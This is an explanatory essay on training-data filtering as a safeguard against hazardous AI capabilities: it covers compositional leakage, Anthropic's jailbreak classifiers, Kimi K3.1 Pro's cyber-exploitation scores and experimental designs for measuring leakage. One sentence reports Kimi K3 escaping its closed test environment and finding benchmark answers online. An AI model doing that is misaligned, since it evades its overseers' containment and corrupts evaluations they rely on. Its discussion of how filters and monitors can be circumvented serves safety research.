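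An earlier result is closer to compositional leakage. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions. But the AI also combined ideas that were already in the mathematical literature, much as a filtered model would have to combine harmless documents.

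### Why a laboratory is different

Mathematics suits this kind of search because the premises determine the answer and a computer can check each proof. A model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, so wrong attempts matter little. Yang chose theorems and algorithms for the pilot studies because a computer can check both automatically.

In laboratory science, reasoning can suggest what to try but often cannot show whether it works. Suppose each of a model's suggestions for the honey cake has a 1 percent chance of being right. If the suggestions were proofs, a computer could check a hundred of them quickly. But the batter has to rest overnight, so a cook who bakes one cake a day would need 100 days on average to find a suggestion that works. The cook could also ruin a good recipe by burning the butter, because it is hard to learn from text when butter is brown enough.

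Epoch AI's task falls between the two. Its experiments ran entirely on computers, but the results varied by chance, and both models exploited this by repeating runs. An agent that treats a lucky measurement as a discovery will make the same mistake in a laboratory, where each mistake uses up materials and time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a blog post on a related test, lists the need for data from real-world experiments as a possible bottleneck in AI progress.

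Automated laboratories could remove part of this obstacle. Zhang Jiaxin describes research teams developing systems in which AI plans an experiment, robots run it, and the results shape the next hypothesis. With 20 robot-run ovens, the search for the cake would take five days instead of 100, although each batter would still need to rest overnight. The robots would also measure things that no document records, so removing documents would no longer keep those facts from the model.

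Robots would replace a cook's manual skill only for procedures that someone had already automated. They would also need ingredients, equipment and an operator. The operator could refuse to run a dangerous experiment, but that safeguard does not exist when a model can reach the answer by reasoning alone.

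## What developers report from deployed models

Companies have also filtered the training data of deployed models, which are much larger and better at reasoning than the research models, but they have published little about the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly described their decisions, while Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has released a rare pair of scores for one model trained with and without the deleted data.

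### Anthropic's choice of classifiers over filtering

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. The main one is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak. The paper does not list data filtering among these measures.

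Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" in training Opus 4, including deduplication and classification. It uses nearly the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model. It is unclear from either description whether these methods removed hazardous material or only other unwanted content, such as spam. A participant in an online discussion said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material for Opus 4, hoping to bring the model below the threshold for stricter safeguards, and that the result was inconclusive. Neither of Anthropic's descriptions confirms this.

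In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, accepted the main attraction of filtering, which is that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if the model has no dangerous knowledge. But when Anthropic looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons, it found that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what its models could do.

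Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was unsure whether the reduction in risk would be worth that loss. Wei also expected filtering to become less reliable as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update when users find new jailbreaks. Wei did not rule out filtering for other subjects, such as research papers on how developers keep AI systems under control, where removing the text would do little harm to legitimate users.

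Wei gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how small the "relatively small effects" were. The results of the published experiment by Chen and colleagues would fit that description, but Wei may have been describing later, unpublished work.

Wei also did not say why narrow filtering achieved so little. Missed documents, fragments and inference could all have contributed, or the tests may have depended mostly on general scientific skill, which a narrow filter is designed to preserve. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic did not find filtering sufficient for its purposes, but it does almost nothing to establish which kind of leakage was responsible.

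### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but did not think that others should change their minds about filtering because of it. O'Brien, who was not speaking for any employer, listed what Wei had left out:

- how much dangerous ability the filter removed, and how much related dual-use knowledge went with it, compared with an unfiltered model;
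- whether the filter was a simple list of banned words or a pipeline with several stages;
- whether Anthropic tried to repair any lost scientific knowledge by fine-tuning on safe data;
- whether it replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects;
- whether it tested the models with textbook-style questions or with practical tasks written by experts;
- whether it ran these experiments at all, or extrapolated from simpler ones.

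Cost alone would not have prevented Anthropic from running them. Another participant estimated that training a model with six billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, which is very little for a large AI company. O'Brien's team used a model of that size, though, and the results might not hold for one as large as Opus 4.

When a developer deletes documents, it has to replace them if the model is to train on the same amount of text. O'Brien considers the choice of replacement subtle but important. Chen and colleagues drew extra documents from a larger general pool. O'Brien's team used additional general biology, which O'Brien said prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Although multiple-choice tests have limitations, O'Brien took the team's results as a sign that a model could lose dangerous abilities while keeping a college-level understanding of biology.

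Replacement could have a drawback that the exchange did not cover, because it gives the model more of the general science from which it might infer the deleted material. This may hardly matter for small models that answer immediately. For a model that can reason at length, the replacement text that best preserves its usefulness could also leave it most able to infer what was removed. A developer could test this by filling the gap with biology in one model and unrelated text in another, then giving both time to reason about the removed subject.

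O'Brien agreed that crude filtering will struggle to separate dangerous knowledge from closely related science, but the trade-off depends on who needs that science. If few customers do, and most of the risk comes from the general public, a company could train one filtered model and make two versions of it. The general version would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99 percent of users, with knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate. The specialist version would first train on the deleted documents and other sensitive material, and would be available only to registered users, such as biologists.

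Anthropic already uses its classifiers to make a similar distinction, exempting some customers from certain blocks after checking that they are legitimate organisations with basic security and a record of following its rules. Under O'Brien's proposal, the difference would be in the models' weights, so an ordinary user who got past every classifier would still be using a model that had not been trained on the specialist material. Running two models would bring little benefit, however, if the general model could infer most of that material from its other training data.

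The proposal also relies on a filtered model being able to learn the missing subject later. Someone who stole the filtered model and had enough of the right text could therefore teach it that subject too.

Finally, O'Brien said that Anthropic can reject filtering because it has other safeguards, which developers of open-weight models lack. O'Brien hoped to study how the effects of filtering change with scale, but said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, which was also interested, did not have enough computing power.

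### A dispute about evidence

One participant suggested that filtering may matter less as models improve, because a better model can infer the missing parts from what it knows. Another replied that this was plausible but seemed to lack evidence. The second participant also pointed out that Wei's remark about tools was an expectation, not a result, and that Wei had not explained why Anthropic had become less positive about filtering since the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The company might simply have switched to a cheaper method.

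A third participant answered that there was plenty of evidence, because a good argument should itself make people more confident in its conclusion. This participant and the sceptic were using "evidence" differently. In the broader sense, there is clearly some evidence. Models have combined facts that no training document connected, and AI has proved theorems that nobody had published, so inference is a reasonable worry. In the narrower sense, the sceptic was right about Wei's statement, which contains no measurement of inference. Direct comparisons of filtered and unfiltered text models also weigh against the first participant's claim so far, since filters set larger models back at least as much as smaller ones. However, those models were small and mostly answered without reasoning. To support the claim, someone would have to show that a filtered model catches up with an unfiltered one as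 both become better at reasoning, and that hazardous text left in the corpus does not explain the improvement.

### OpenAI's reused filter

OpenAI has disclosed even less. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the relevant sentence from the document that accompanied OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

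The sentence shows that a leading company considered filtering worth doing for a model it could not withdraw after release. It doesn't give the share of hazardous documents the filter caught or the score of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can use it to calculate how much hazardous knowledge survived. Reusing a filter also means that a newer model's training data is selected by the same rules, although that model may be better at drawing conclusions from the documents that remain. Even if the filter worked equally well the second time, tests of GPT-4o would not show what the later model could infer.

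Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to study filtering properly but keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily during post-training. It traced the rise to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to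 success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. In its internal test, the model receives a short hint, along with the source code and compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores, including one for a competitor's open-weight model.

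| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

Guessing almost never gives control of a program, so the chance score is close to zero and the surviving share is 81.0 ÷ 90.5, or about 90 percent. The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. Allowing three attempts also hides part of the filter's effect. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the unfiltered model would succeed on about 54 percent of attempts and the filtered model on about 43 percent, and the surviving share would be 78 percent. This is only a rough illustration because real tasks differ in difficulty, but a test on which the unfiltered model scores above 90 percent leaves little room to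 show what the extra data added.

More surprisingly, K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over K3 without the security data, compared with 57.2 points with it, so about 83 percent of the improvement survived. If Moonshot had found and removed the main sources of the skill, most of the improvement should have disappeared. Either the removal was incomplete or the skill had other sources.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the removal took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. These comparisons support the claim that the release adds little to what attackers already have. Moonshot did not claim that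 the model was incapable of hacking, which would need a different kind of evidence.

An independent test supports the view that models keep much of their ability after filtering. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. The filtered Kimi model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

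### What could explain the remaining 81 percent

K3.1 Pro could be a large-scale example of compositional leakage. Exploiting a flaw requires a detailed understanding of how a program behaves, including on inputs its author never expected, and programmers need much the same understanding to find and fix bugs. A model that becomes an excellent programmer may therefore become a good hacker without reading anything about hacking. Moonshot deliberately preserved the model's programming ability, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, close to the best closed models.

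But hazardous material may also have survived the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which suggests that Moonshot did not repeat the original pretraining. Whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining would then still be in the weights, even if Moonshot thoroughly filtered the data for later stages. Security knowledge is also scattered through ordinary programming text. A note explaining the reason for a three-line code change may describe a flaw precisely without using security terms, so a filter could easily miss it.

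Post-training is another possible source. Moonshot used much more computation to post-train K3.1 Pro than K3, across hundreds of kinds of tasks. This could have taught K3.1 Pro to keep going after a failure, test its guesses and use knowledge that K3 already had but rarely applied.

K3's score of 33 percent may have been unusually low for a separate reason. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a poor result on another test of exploiting flaws, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links to allegations of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If those outputs contained few examples of hacking, K3 could have gained Fable's general ability without that skill. Almost any further training might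 then have raised the score sharply.

Finally, the model had a lot of help in the test. Maier reports that Moonshot mostly ran Kimi inside Claude Code, software that lets a model read files and run commands. A model that can run a program, see what happens and try again can discover facts about the program that were not in any training document. The hint and the source code narrowed the search further.

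The two K3.1 Pro scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because under any of them, a model would keep much of its ability after the security data was removed. Unlike the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch, Moonshot's pair shows only the effect of removing the later security data, not where the rest of the skill came from. The following comparisons would help.

| Possible source | Comparison | Result that would support it |
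|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from K3's pretraining | Fine-tune K3 briefly on a few security tasks | Its score rises quickly towards 81% |
| Missed documents and fragments | Remove more and more suspected security text | The score keeps falling while programming scores hold steady |
| Ordinary programming | Keep the security removal but also cut general programming tasks | Hacking and programming scores fall together |
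| Later training | Test the filtered model at several points in reinforcement learning | The score rises although the model sees no security exercises |
| Tools and hints | Repeat the test without running code, then without the hint | The score drops sharply |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the results of testing them would overlap. For example, cutting programming tasks might also cut security fragments hidden in them. Training another copy of a three-trillion-parameter model is also expensive, but removing tools or hints requires no new training, and Moonshot could test saved copies from earlier in post-training if it kept them. Since the weights are public, other researchers can run the tool tests on the released model, though not on the version that scored 90.5 percent.

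### Search tools and what the user could find alone

Wei's worry about tools applies even if the filter is perfect. A model that learned nothing about a forbidden subject in training can still search the web and read about it when a user asks. A developer therefore can't infer much from the training data about what the model can do with a browser.

One participant in the discussion of Wei's post used this to argue against filtering altogether. To stop the model from looking up the knowledge, a developer must either train it not to or monitor what it reads and writes. The participant argued that if those methods work, the filter is unnecessary.

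Safeguards such as monitoring make filtering unnecessary only if they work nearly every time. Suppose monitoring stops 90 of 100 dangerous requests, and a filter makes the model useless for half of the ten that get through. The filter has then halved the number of successful requests. If the model can search, the filter may defeat only one of the ten, which makes it less useful but not worthless. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer. A user can try to make up for the filter with search, but has to connect the model to a search engine and find pages that contain the missing information.

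Defenders of filtering can also reply, as O'Brien and colleagues did about their open-book test, that the user could have searched too. If the answer is on a public page, a model that fetches it saves the user a few minutes. Anthropic similarly says that its safeguards for Opus 4 are not meant to stop people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information.

The reply is much weaker for long projects. The experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. These processes need a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have at least one step where people get stuck. A person who is stuck may not know what to search for, which of two conflicting pages to trust, or why the last attempt failed.

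A person searching for the secret honey cake recipe may find only the newspaper review that mentions a nutty taste. With the same search engine, a model with some general knowledge of cookery may identify browned butter as a likely cause, look up how to brown it, and then get the user's feedback on the first cake. The model gets further because it can use harmless knowledge to work out what to search for, and no filter aimed at the recipe would have removed that knowledge.

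The fair comparison is therefore between people who have only a search engine and people who also have a model. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a task with search alone, 34 with search and an unfiltered model, and 30 with search and a filtered one. Search accounts for only 10 of the successes, so the unfiltered model helped another 24 people, and the filter prevented four of those successes. If only 12 people with the filtered model had succeeded, the filter would have removed nearly all of the model's contribution, even though everyone could search the web.

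A developer could instead limit the claim to a model without search, but would then have to make sure that the model has no access to search. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from its closed test environment and found the benchmark's answers online.

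## How to measure compositional leakage

Moonshot's two scores for K3.1 Pro fit at least five explanations, and the scores from Anthropic's filtering experiment fit nearly as many. To separate inference from the other sources, a developer needs more models and more tests. Researchers have already tried most of the necessary steps, but on different models and for different purposes, and none of the studies described so far combines them.

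| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Train matched models with no filter, a narrow filter and a broad filter | Tried on text and proteins |
| Test the components and the composed task separately | Tried with invented facts, not on filtered models |
| Show the answer options without the questions | Tried, with other models doing the guessing |
| Compare quick answers with long reasoning | Proposal for matched filtered and unfiltered models |
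| Train further on harmless data | Tried on text and proteins |
| Repeat at several model sizes | Tried on text and proteins |
| Put back known doses of the removed text | Tried with Spanish as a harmless stand-in |
| Estimate the score with no missed documents | Proposal for web text |
| Plant harmless facts in the filtered corpus | Proposal |
| Trace answers to documents and retrain without them | Tried with English grammar |

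### Three models that differ only in their filter

The basic experiment compares three models, each trained from scratch on a different version of the same corpus. The first version is the full corpus. The second is narrowly filtered to remove the hazardous documents but keep the related science. The third is broadly filtered to remove the related science too. If the second model answers more questions about the hazardous subject correctly than the third, the difference comes from the related science or from hazardous text that only the broad filter caught.

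The models should otherwise match in size, starting weights and number of training tokens. The text that replaces whatever the filter removed should also be the same for every model, and preferably cover unrelated subjects, so that it gives them no extra material to infer from.

Igor Shilov and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles classed as biology, 3.7 percent of the text, and their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. An unfiltered model would need about 5 percent of its training computation to predict biology as well as the weakly filtered model did, and 4 percent to match the strictly filtered one. For the neighbouring sciences, the figures were 93 and 33 percent. The strict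 filter therefore made the model much worse at predicting the neighbouring sciences but only slightly worse at predicting biology. At that size, neighbouring articles seem to have taught the model little biology, though a test of loss on a small model would miss most kinds of reasoning.

A broad filter also removes a lot of text, and the amount removed could affect the results as well as the subject. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a control for this, in which a model is trained with random text removed instead. The same study shows why results from the narrow filter alone are hard to interpret. The researchers deleted every Persian sentence that named both halves of a fact, and their model still answered many of the Persian questions about those facts. It could have transferred the facts from English or learned them from Persian text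 that the deletion missed.

Developers should also compare the models question by question, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others in the average. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, then retrained it without the sentences that paired the two halves of facts it had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, or 84 percent of its original level. But the published figures imply that the model lost 261 of the 660 or so facts it had known, so only about 60 percent of the targeted facts survived. It also gained about 160 others, some for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, with Warsaw gone from the training data, it no longer competed with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

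### Testing the parts, the whole and the guesses

Component tests show whether a model has learned the individual facts it would need to combine. For the honey cake, they would cover the taste of browned butter, the effect of resting a batter overnight and the usual proportions of such cakes. The composed task would be to work out the bakery's method.

Suppose a model knows these three components 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. If its knowledge of each is independent, it knows all three about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50). A composed score well above half would suggest that some correct answers came from another source, such as a recipe the filter missed, a lucky guess or another way to make the cake. A score far below half would mean that the model often knows the components but fails to combine them. This failure is a much weaker safeguard than a missing component, because a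 larger model or a longer attempt might succeed.

To measure guessing, the developer gives each model the answer options without the questions. Each model's score on this test then replaces chance in the formula for the surviving share. O'Brien and colleagues had three other models do the guessing, but the filtered model should take the test itself. Suppose the filtered model scores 38 percent with the questions and 31 percent without them, and the unfiltered model scores 62 and 33. The surviving share is (38 − 31) ÷ (62 − 33), or 24 percent. Using the usual 25 percent for chance would give 35 percent. The correction can remove too much, because a model that knows the subject can use real knowledge to reject an absurd option. Written answers, graded by someone who does not know which model produced them, avoid most of this problem.

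The developer should repeat this check after every elicitation attempt. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to tune small changes to their filtered models' internal activations. The changes worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but failed on the fill-in test. The researchers suspect the tuning taught the models general tricks for choosing between options.

### More time, more training and larger models

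All three models should then take the tests in three ways: answering immediately, answering after long reasoning, and answering after further training on harmless data. The most informative result is how the score gap between the narrowly and broadly filtered models changes across these conditions. Long reasoning adds no training data, so if it widens the gap, the narrowly filtered model is probably using the nearby science in a way it could not in a quick answer. But reasoning can also help a model recall something it has only partly memorized, so the dose experiment described below is still necessary.

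Further training on permitted data closed much of the gap for Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model, so all the models need the same extra training for the comparison to be valid.

How quickly a model relearns the forbidden subject is a poorer measure of what it lacks, because the speed depends partly on how its weights are scaled. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers rescaled some of the weights in one of O'Brien's filtered models, which required no new data and did not change the model's answers. After 293 training updates, the rescaled model reached 69 percent accuracy on its training examples, the same as the unfiltered model. Without the rescaling, the filtered model reached 59 percent.

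Testing models of several sizes would show whether the gap between narrow and broad filtering grows with model size, but two complications affect the trend. Roland and colleagues gave every filtered model the same 512 passages to relearn from, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. This may explain some of the resistance they saw in larger models. Shilov's team also cites research on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of missed documents, a few could help a very large model rebuild the filtered knowledge as much as they help a small one, despite being a far smaller share of its training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction for missed documents at one model size will hold at another.

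### Separating missed documents from inference

A developer can estimate what documents the filter missed contribute by putting known amounts of removed text back and measuring how the score changes. Shilov's team set the precedent with a mix of English children's stories and Spanish translations, treating Spanish as the forbidden knowledge. They had made the translations themselves, so they knew how much Spanish each model saw. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then plotted each model's loss on Spanish against the amount of Spanish it was trained on.

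They used this curve to judge selective gradient masking, a training method that steers what a model learns from labelled forbidden text into a removable part of the network. In one run, they hid the labels on 20 percent of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, and cut out the removable part after training. The remaining 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens. Their leakage figure is the ratio of the two:

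leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.7 percent

Leakage at this model size stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the labels hidden, and was higher in smaller models. A filter's leakage on this measure is always 100 percent, because the model trains normally on every document the filter misses.

For compositional leakage, the point that matters on such a curve is the one where the training data contains no forbidden text. Shilov's team could train that model directly because their labels were perfect. Developers working with web text don't have perfect labels, so they have to extrapolate to that point.

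Suppose a narrow filter removes 980 hazardous documents and has a recall of 98 percent, so about 20 remain in the corpus. The developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and two more with 20 and 40 of the removed documents put back, so the three corpora contain about 20, 40 and 60 hazardous documents. If the models score 38, 40 and 42 percent, a straight line through the scores reaches 36 percent at zero hazardous documents. The filtered corpus should not be counted as the zero dose, because its model's score of 38 percent includes whatever that model learned from the 20 missed documents.

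Each larger dose of hazardous text should contain the smaller ones, so that the corpora differ in the amount of hazardous text and not in the selection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used this design, replacing between 1 and 99 percent of the correct medical answers in a fine-tuning set with harmful ones. The researchers repeated some runs with a new random seed to see how much the results varied by chance.

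The returned documents should also resemble the ones the filter missed. A filter catches the obvious cases and misses odd ones, such as the recipe under a family nickname. The closest match available is probably the documents that only just met the filter's criteria for deletion.

The shape of the curve is a bigger worry. In the Spanish experiment, loss fell quickly when even a little Spanish got past the filter, so the curve was steepest near zero, where a developer with web text has no measurements. The straight line in the example can't be right over the whole range, since it would give the unfiltered model, with 1,000 hazardous documents, a score of 136 percent. A curve that rises with the square root of the number of documents fits the same three scores to within 0.3 points and reaches 32.5 percent at zero. Testing more doses would help a little, but finding and deleting some of the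 20 missed documents would help more, because it would shorten the extrapolation.

Shilov's team also varied how much harmless English text their simulated filter deleted by mistake. A developer could adapt this by deleting harmless science close to the hazardous topic instead of a random sample, and by varying the hazardous and harmless deletions independently. The developer could then measure both effects with one set of models.

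### Checking that the test can detect composition

If a filtered model scores at chance on the composed task, either it inferred nothing or the test could not have detected an inference. The developer can distinguish these cases by planting facts. For example, the developer invents a bakery with an unusual cake and scatters clues to how the cake is made through the harmless part of every corpus, about as often and in as many forms as the clues to the real target. No document gives the method. If the models cannot work it out, we can learn little about composition from their failure on the real task.

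The developer should train a second model on a copy of the corpus that lacks one essential clue. If that model still finds the method, it is guessing. The shuffled questions in *Connecting the Dots* also detect guessing, and they take less compute because they require no extra model.

The developer should also test whether the model learned the individual clues, because a model that never learned them may fail even if it is capable of combining them. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact to the pretraining data made models more likely to learn the fact but did not guarantee that they would.

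Planting puzzles with two, four and eight clues would show how long a chain the test can detect. A developer could then report, for example, that the model solved the planted puzzles with up to four clues but not those with eight, which is more useful than reporting only a pass. However, planted puzzles may be easier than the real task because someone designed them to have an answer.

### A worked example

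The figures below continue the invented example. Every model takes the same four-option test, on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Score | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 62% | 100% |
| Narrowly filtered | 38% | 35% |
| Narrowly filtered, estimated with no missed documents | 36% | 30% |
| Broadly filtered | 27% | 5% |

The unfiltered model beats chance by 37 points. The narrow filter leaves 13 of those points, or 35 percent. Without the documents that filter missed, 11 would remain, or 30 percent. The broad filter leaves 2, or 5 percent. So missed documents account for about 5 percentage points of the 35 percent, and about 24 depend on the nearby harmless text that only the broad filter removes.

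Some of the 24 points may not come from inference. The nearby documents also contain fragments, such as the two sentences about butter and batter in the travel memoir, and the broad filter removes those too. To separate the effect of fragments from that of inference, the developer could train another model on the nearby documents with only the hazardous passages removed, using a token filter like Rathi and Radford's. If this model scored 33 percent, fragments would account for 8 of the 24 points, and the other 16 would be better evidence of composition. The broad filter may also have made the model worse at reading scientific text, which an open-book test would show.

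The scores are also uncertain. If the test has 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, at 95 percent confidence. The estimate of 36 percent has a wider margin, about 4.6 points, because it lies outside the range of doses the developer tested. Together, these margins mean the 24 points could be anywhere from 10 to 39.

Training runs also vary. If runs of the same model had a standard deviation of two points, training each model once would widen the range to between 0 and 49 points, and the experiment would barely show that nearby text mattered. Training each model three times would narrow the range to between 6 and 43 points, but would take 15 runs for the five models in the example. One participant in the discussion of Wei's post estimated that training a six-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000. At that price, the 15 runs would cost about $300,000.

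These figures don't account for errors in the assumptions. With the square-root curve, the estimate falls from 24 points to 15. If the filter's recall was 96 percent, about 41 hazardous documents remain instead of 20, the straight line reaches 34 percent at zero hazardous documents, and the estimate falls from 24 points to 19. A developer should publish the result under each reasonable assumption, because the choice of assumption matters about as much as the statistical error.

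### Tracing an answer back to its documents

The comparison of models shows that nearby text matters, but not which documents. Training-data attribution tries to identify them. The usual tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from its training data:

influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the document's gradient, the direction in which training on the document would move the model's weights, and g(a) is the answer's gradient. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A document gets a high score if training on it would make the answer more likely. Researchers approximate H because computing it exactly is impossible for a large model.

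Grammar offers a harmless way to study what a model learns from indirect evidence. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) examines phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Models trained without any such phrase could still handle the pattern because they had seen related, more common ones. The researchers had to guess in advance which related patterns might matter.

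Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to search for indirect evidence without first guessing which sentences provided it. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that hand-written rules identified as containing it, and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained each model without those 60,000. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

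Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing the evidence for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. For the five patterns common enough to test, removing 60,000 indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 that contained the pattern. However, many sentences containing the pattern remained, which may have limited the drop from the second removal.

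Dai and colleagues' method is the best template for an attribution test of compositional leakage because it ends in retraining, which shows whether the documents mattered. However, they left the direct evidence in the corpus, so they measured what indirect evidence adds to it. A developer would instead have to trace the answers of the narrowly filtered model, which lacks the direct evidence.

Attribution works less well for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of the influence function on facts that their models had learned from known sentences. At best, 35 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both halves of the fact. For one method on Wikipedia, two thirds named only one half, and about a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date. Earlier studies they review found that keyword search was better at finding documents that state a fact.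 But keyword search helps little with composition, because a cookbook that supplies a missing step may share no words with the answer.

Composition is also the hardest case in principle, because influence functions score documents one at a time. If two cookbooks explain that browned butter tastes nutty, removing only one changes nothing, so both may get a low score even though the model needs at least one of them. Sindlinger and colleagues chose facts and grammatical patterns that plausibly depend on specific examples, and they acknowledge that no deletion fully isolates something a model learned by composition. Influence scores also vary between training runs, and neither team tested answers a model reached through long written reasoning.

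*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that different methods can disagree about which data influenced a model, so a dishonest developer could pick the one that supports a preferred claim. Developers should choose more than one method before seeing the results, and treat the flagged documents only as candidates until they have retrained a model without them.

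### What to report and what to keep private

A leakage result is hard to use without the conditions of the test, so a report should name the target task in general terms and give the date, the model's size, the tools it could use and the elicitation effort. For example, an evaluator could write, "In December 2026, a filtered model with seven billion parameters, able to run code but not to search the web, completed 3 of 100 attempts at the stand-in task after $5,000 of elicitation, compared with 41 for the matched unfiltered model." These conditions can change, and a reader who knows the date and the budget can judge whether a newer model or a better-funded attacker would do better.

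Maiwald and colleagues give a good example of how to report effort. They tested their recovering models only at intervals, so they gave the compute used as a range, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) for the case that needed the most. They converted this to between 12 and 20 hours on one GPU and stated the hourly price they assumed. A report on compositional leakage should add the number of training runs, the scores for guessing, the assumed recall and the hardest planted puzzle that the models solved.

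The test questions may be hazardous, and they stop working as a test if they leak into later training data. Developers can publish the component questions and the planted puzzles, which are harmless, and keep the real composed task with a small group of testers. An outside evaluator can run that task and publish only the totals. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file before testing begins, to prove that nobody changed the questions afterwards.

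Some by-products need the same care. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their model weights, the removed data and their fine-tuning code. In a dose experiment, the developer deliberately trains models on hazardous documents, so it should restrict access to those models and delete them when the work is done. The most sensitive by-product may be the list of documents that a successful attribution test produces, because it would show a reader which harmless and probably public documents to combine.
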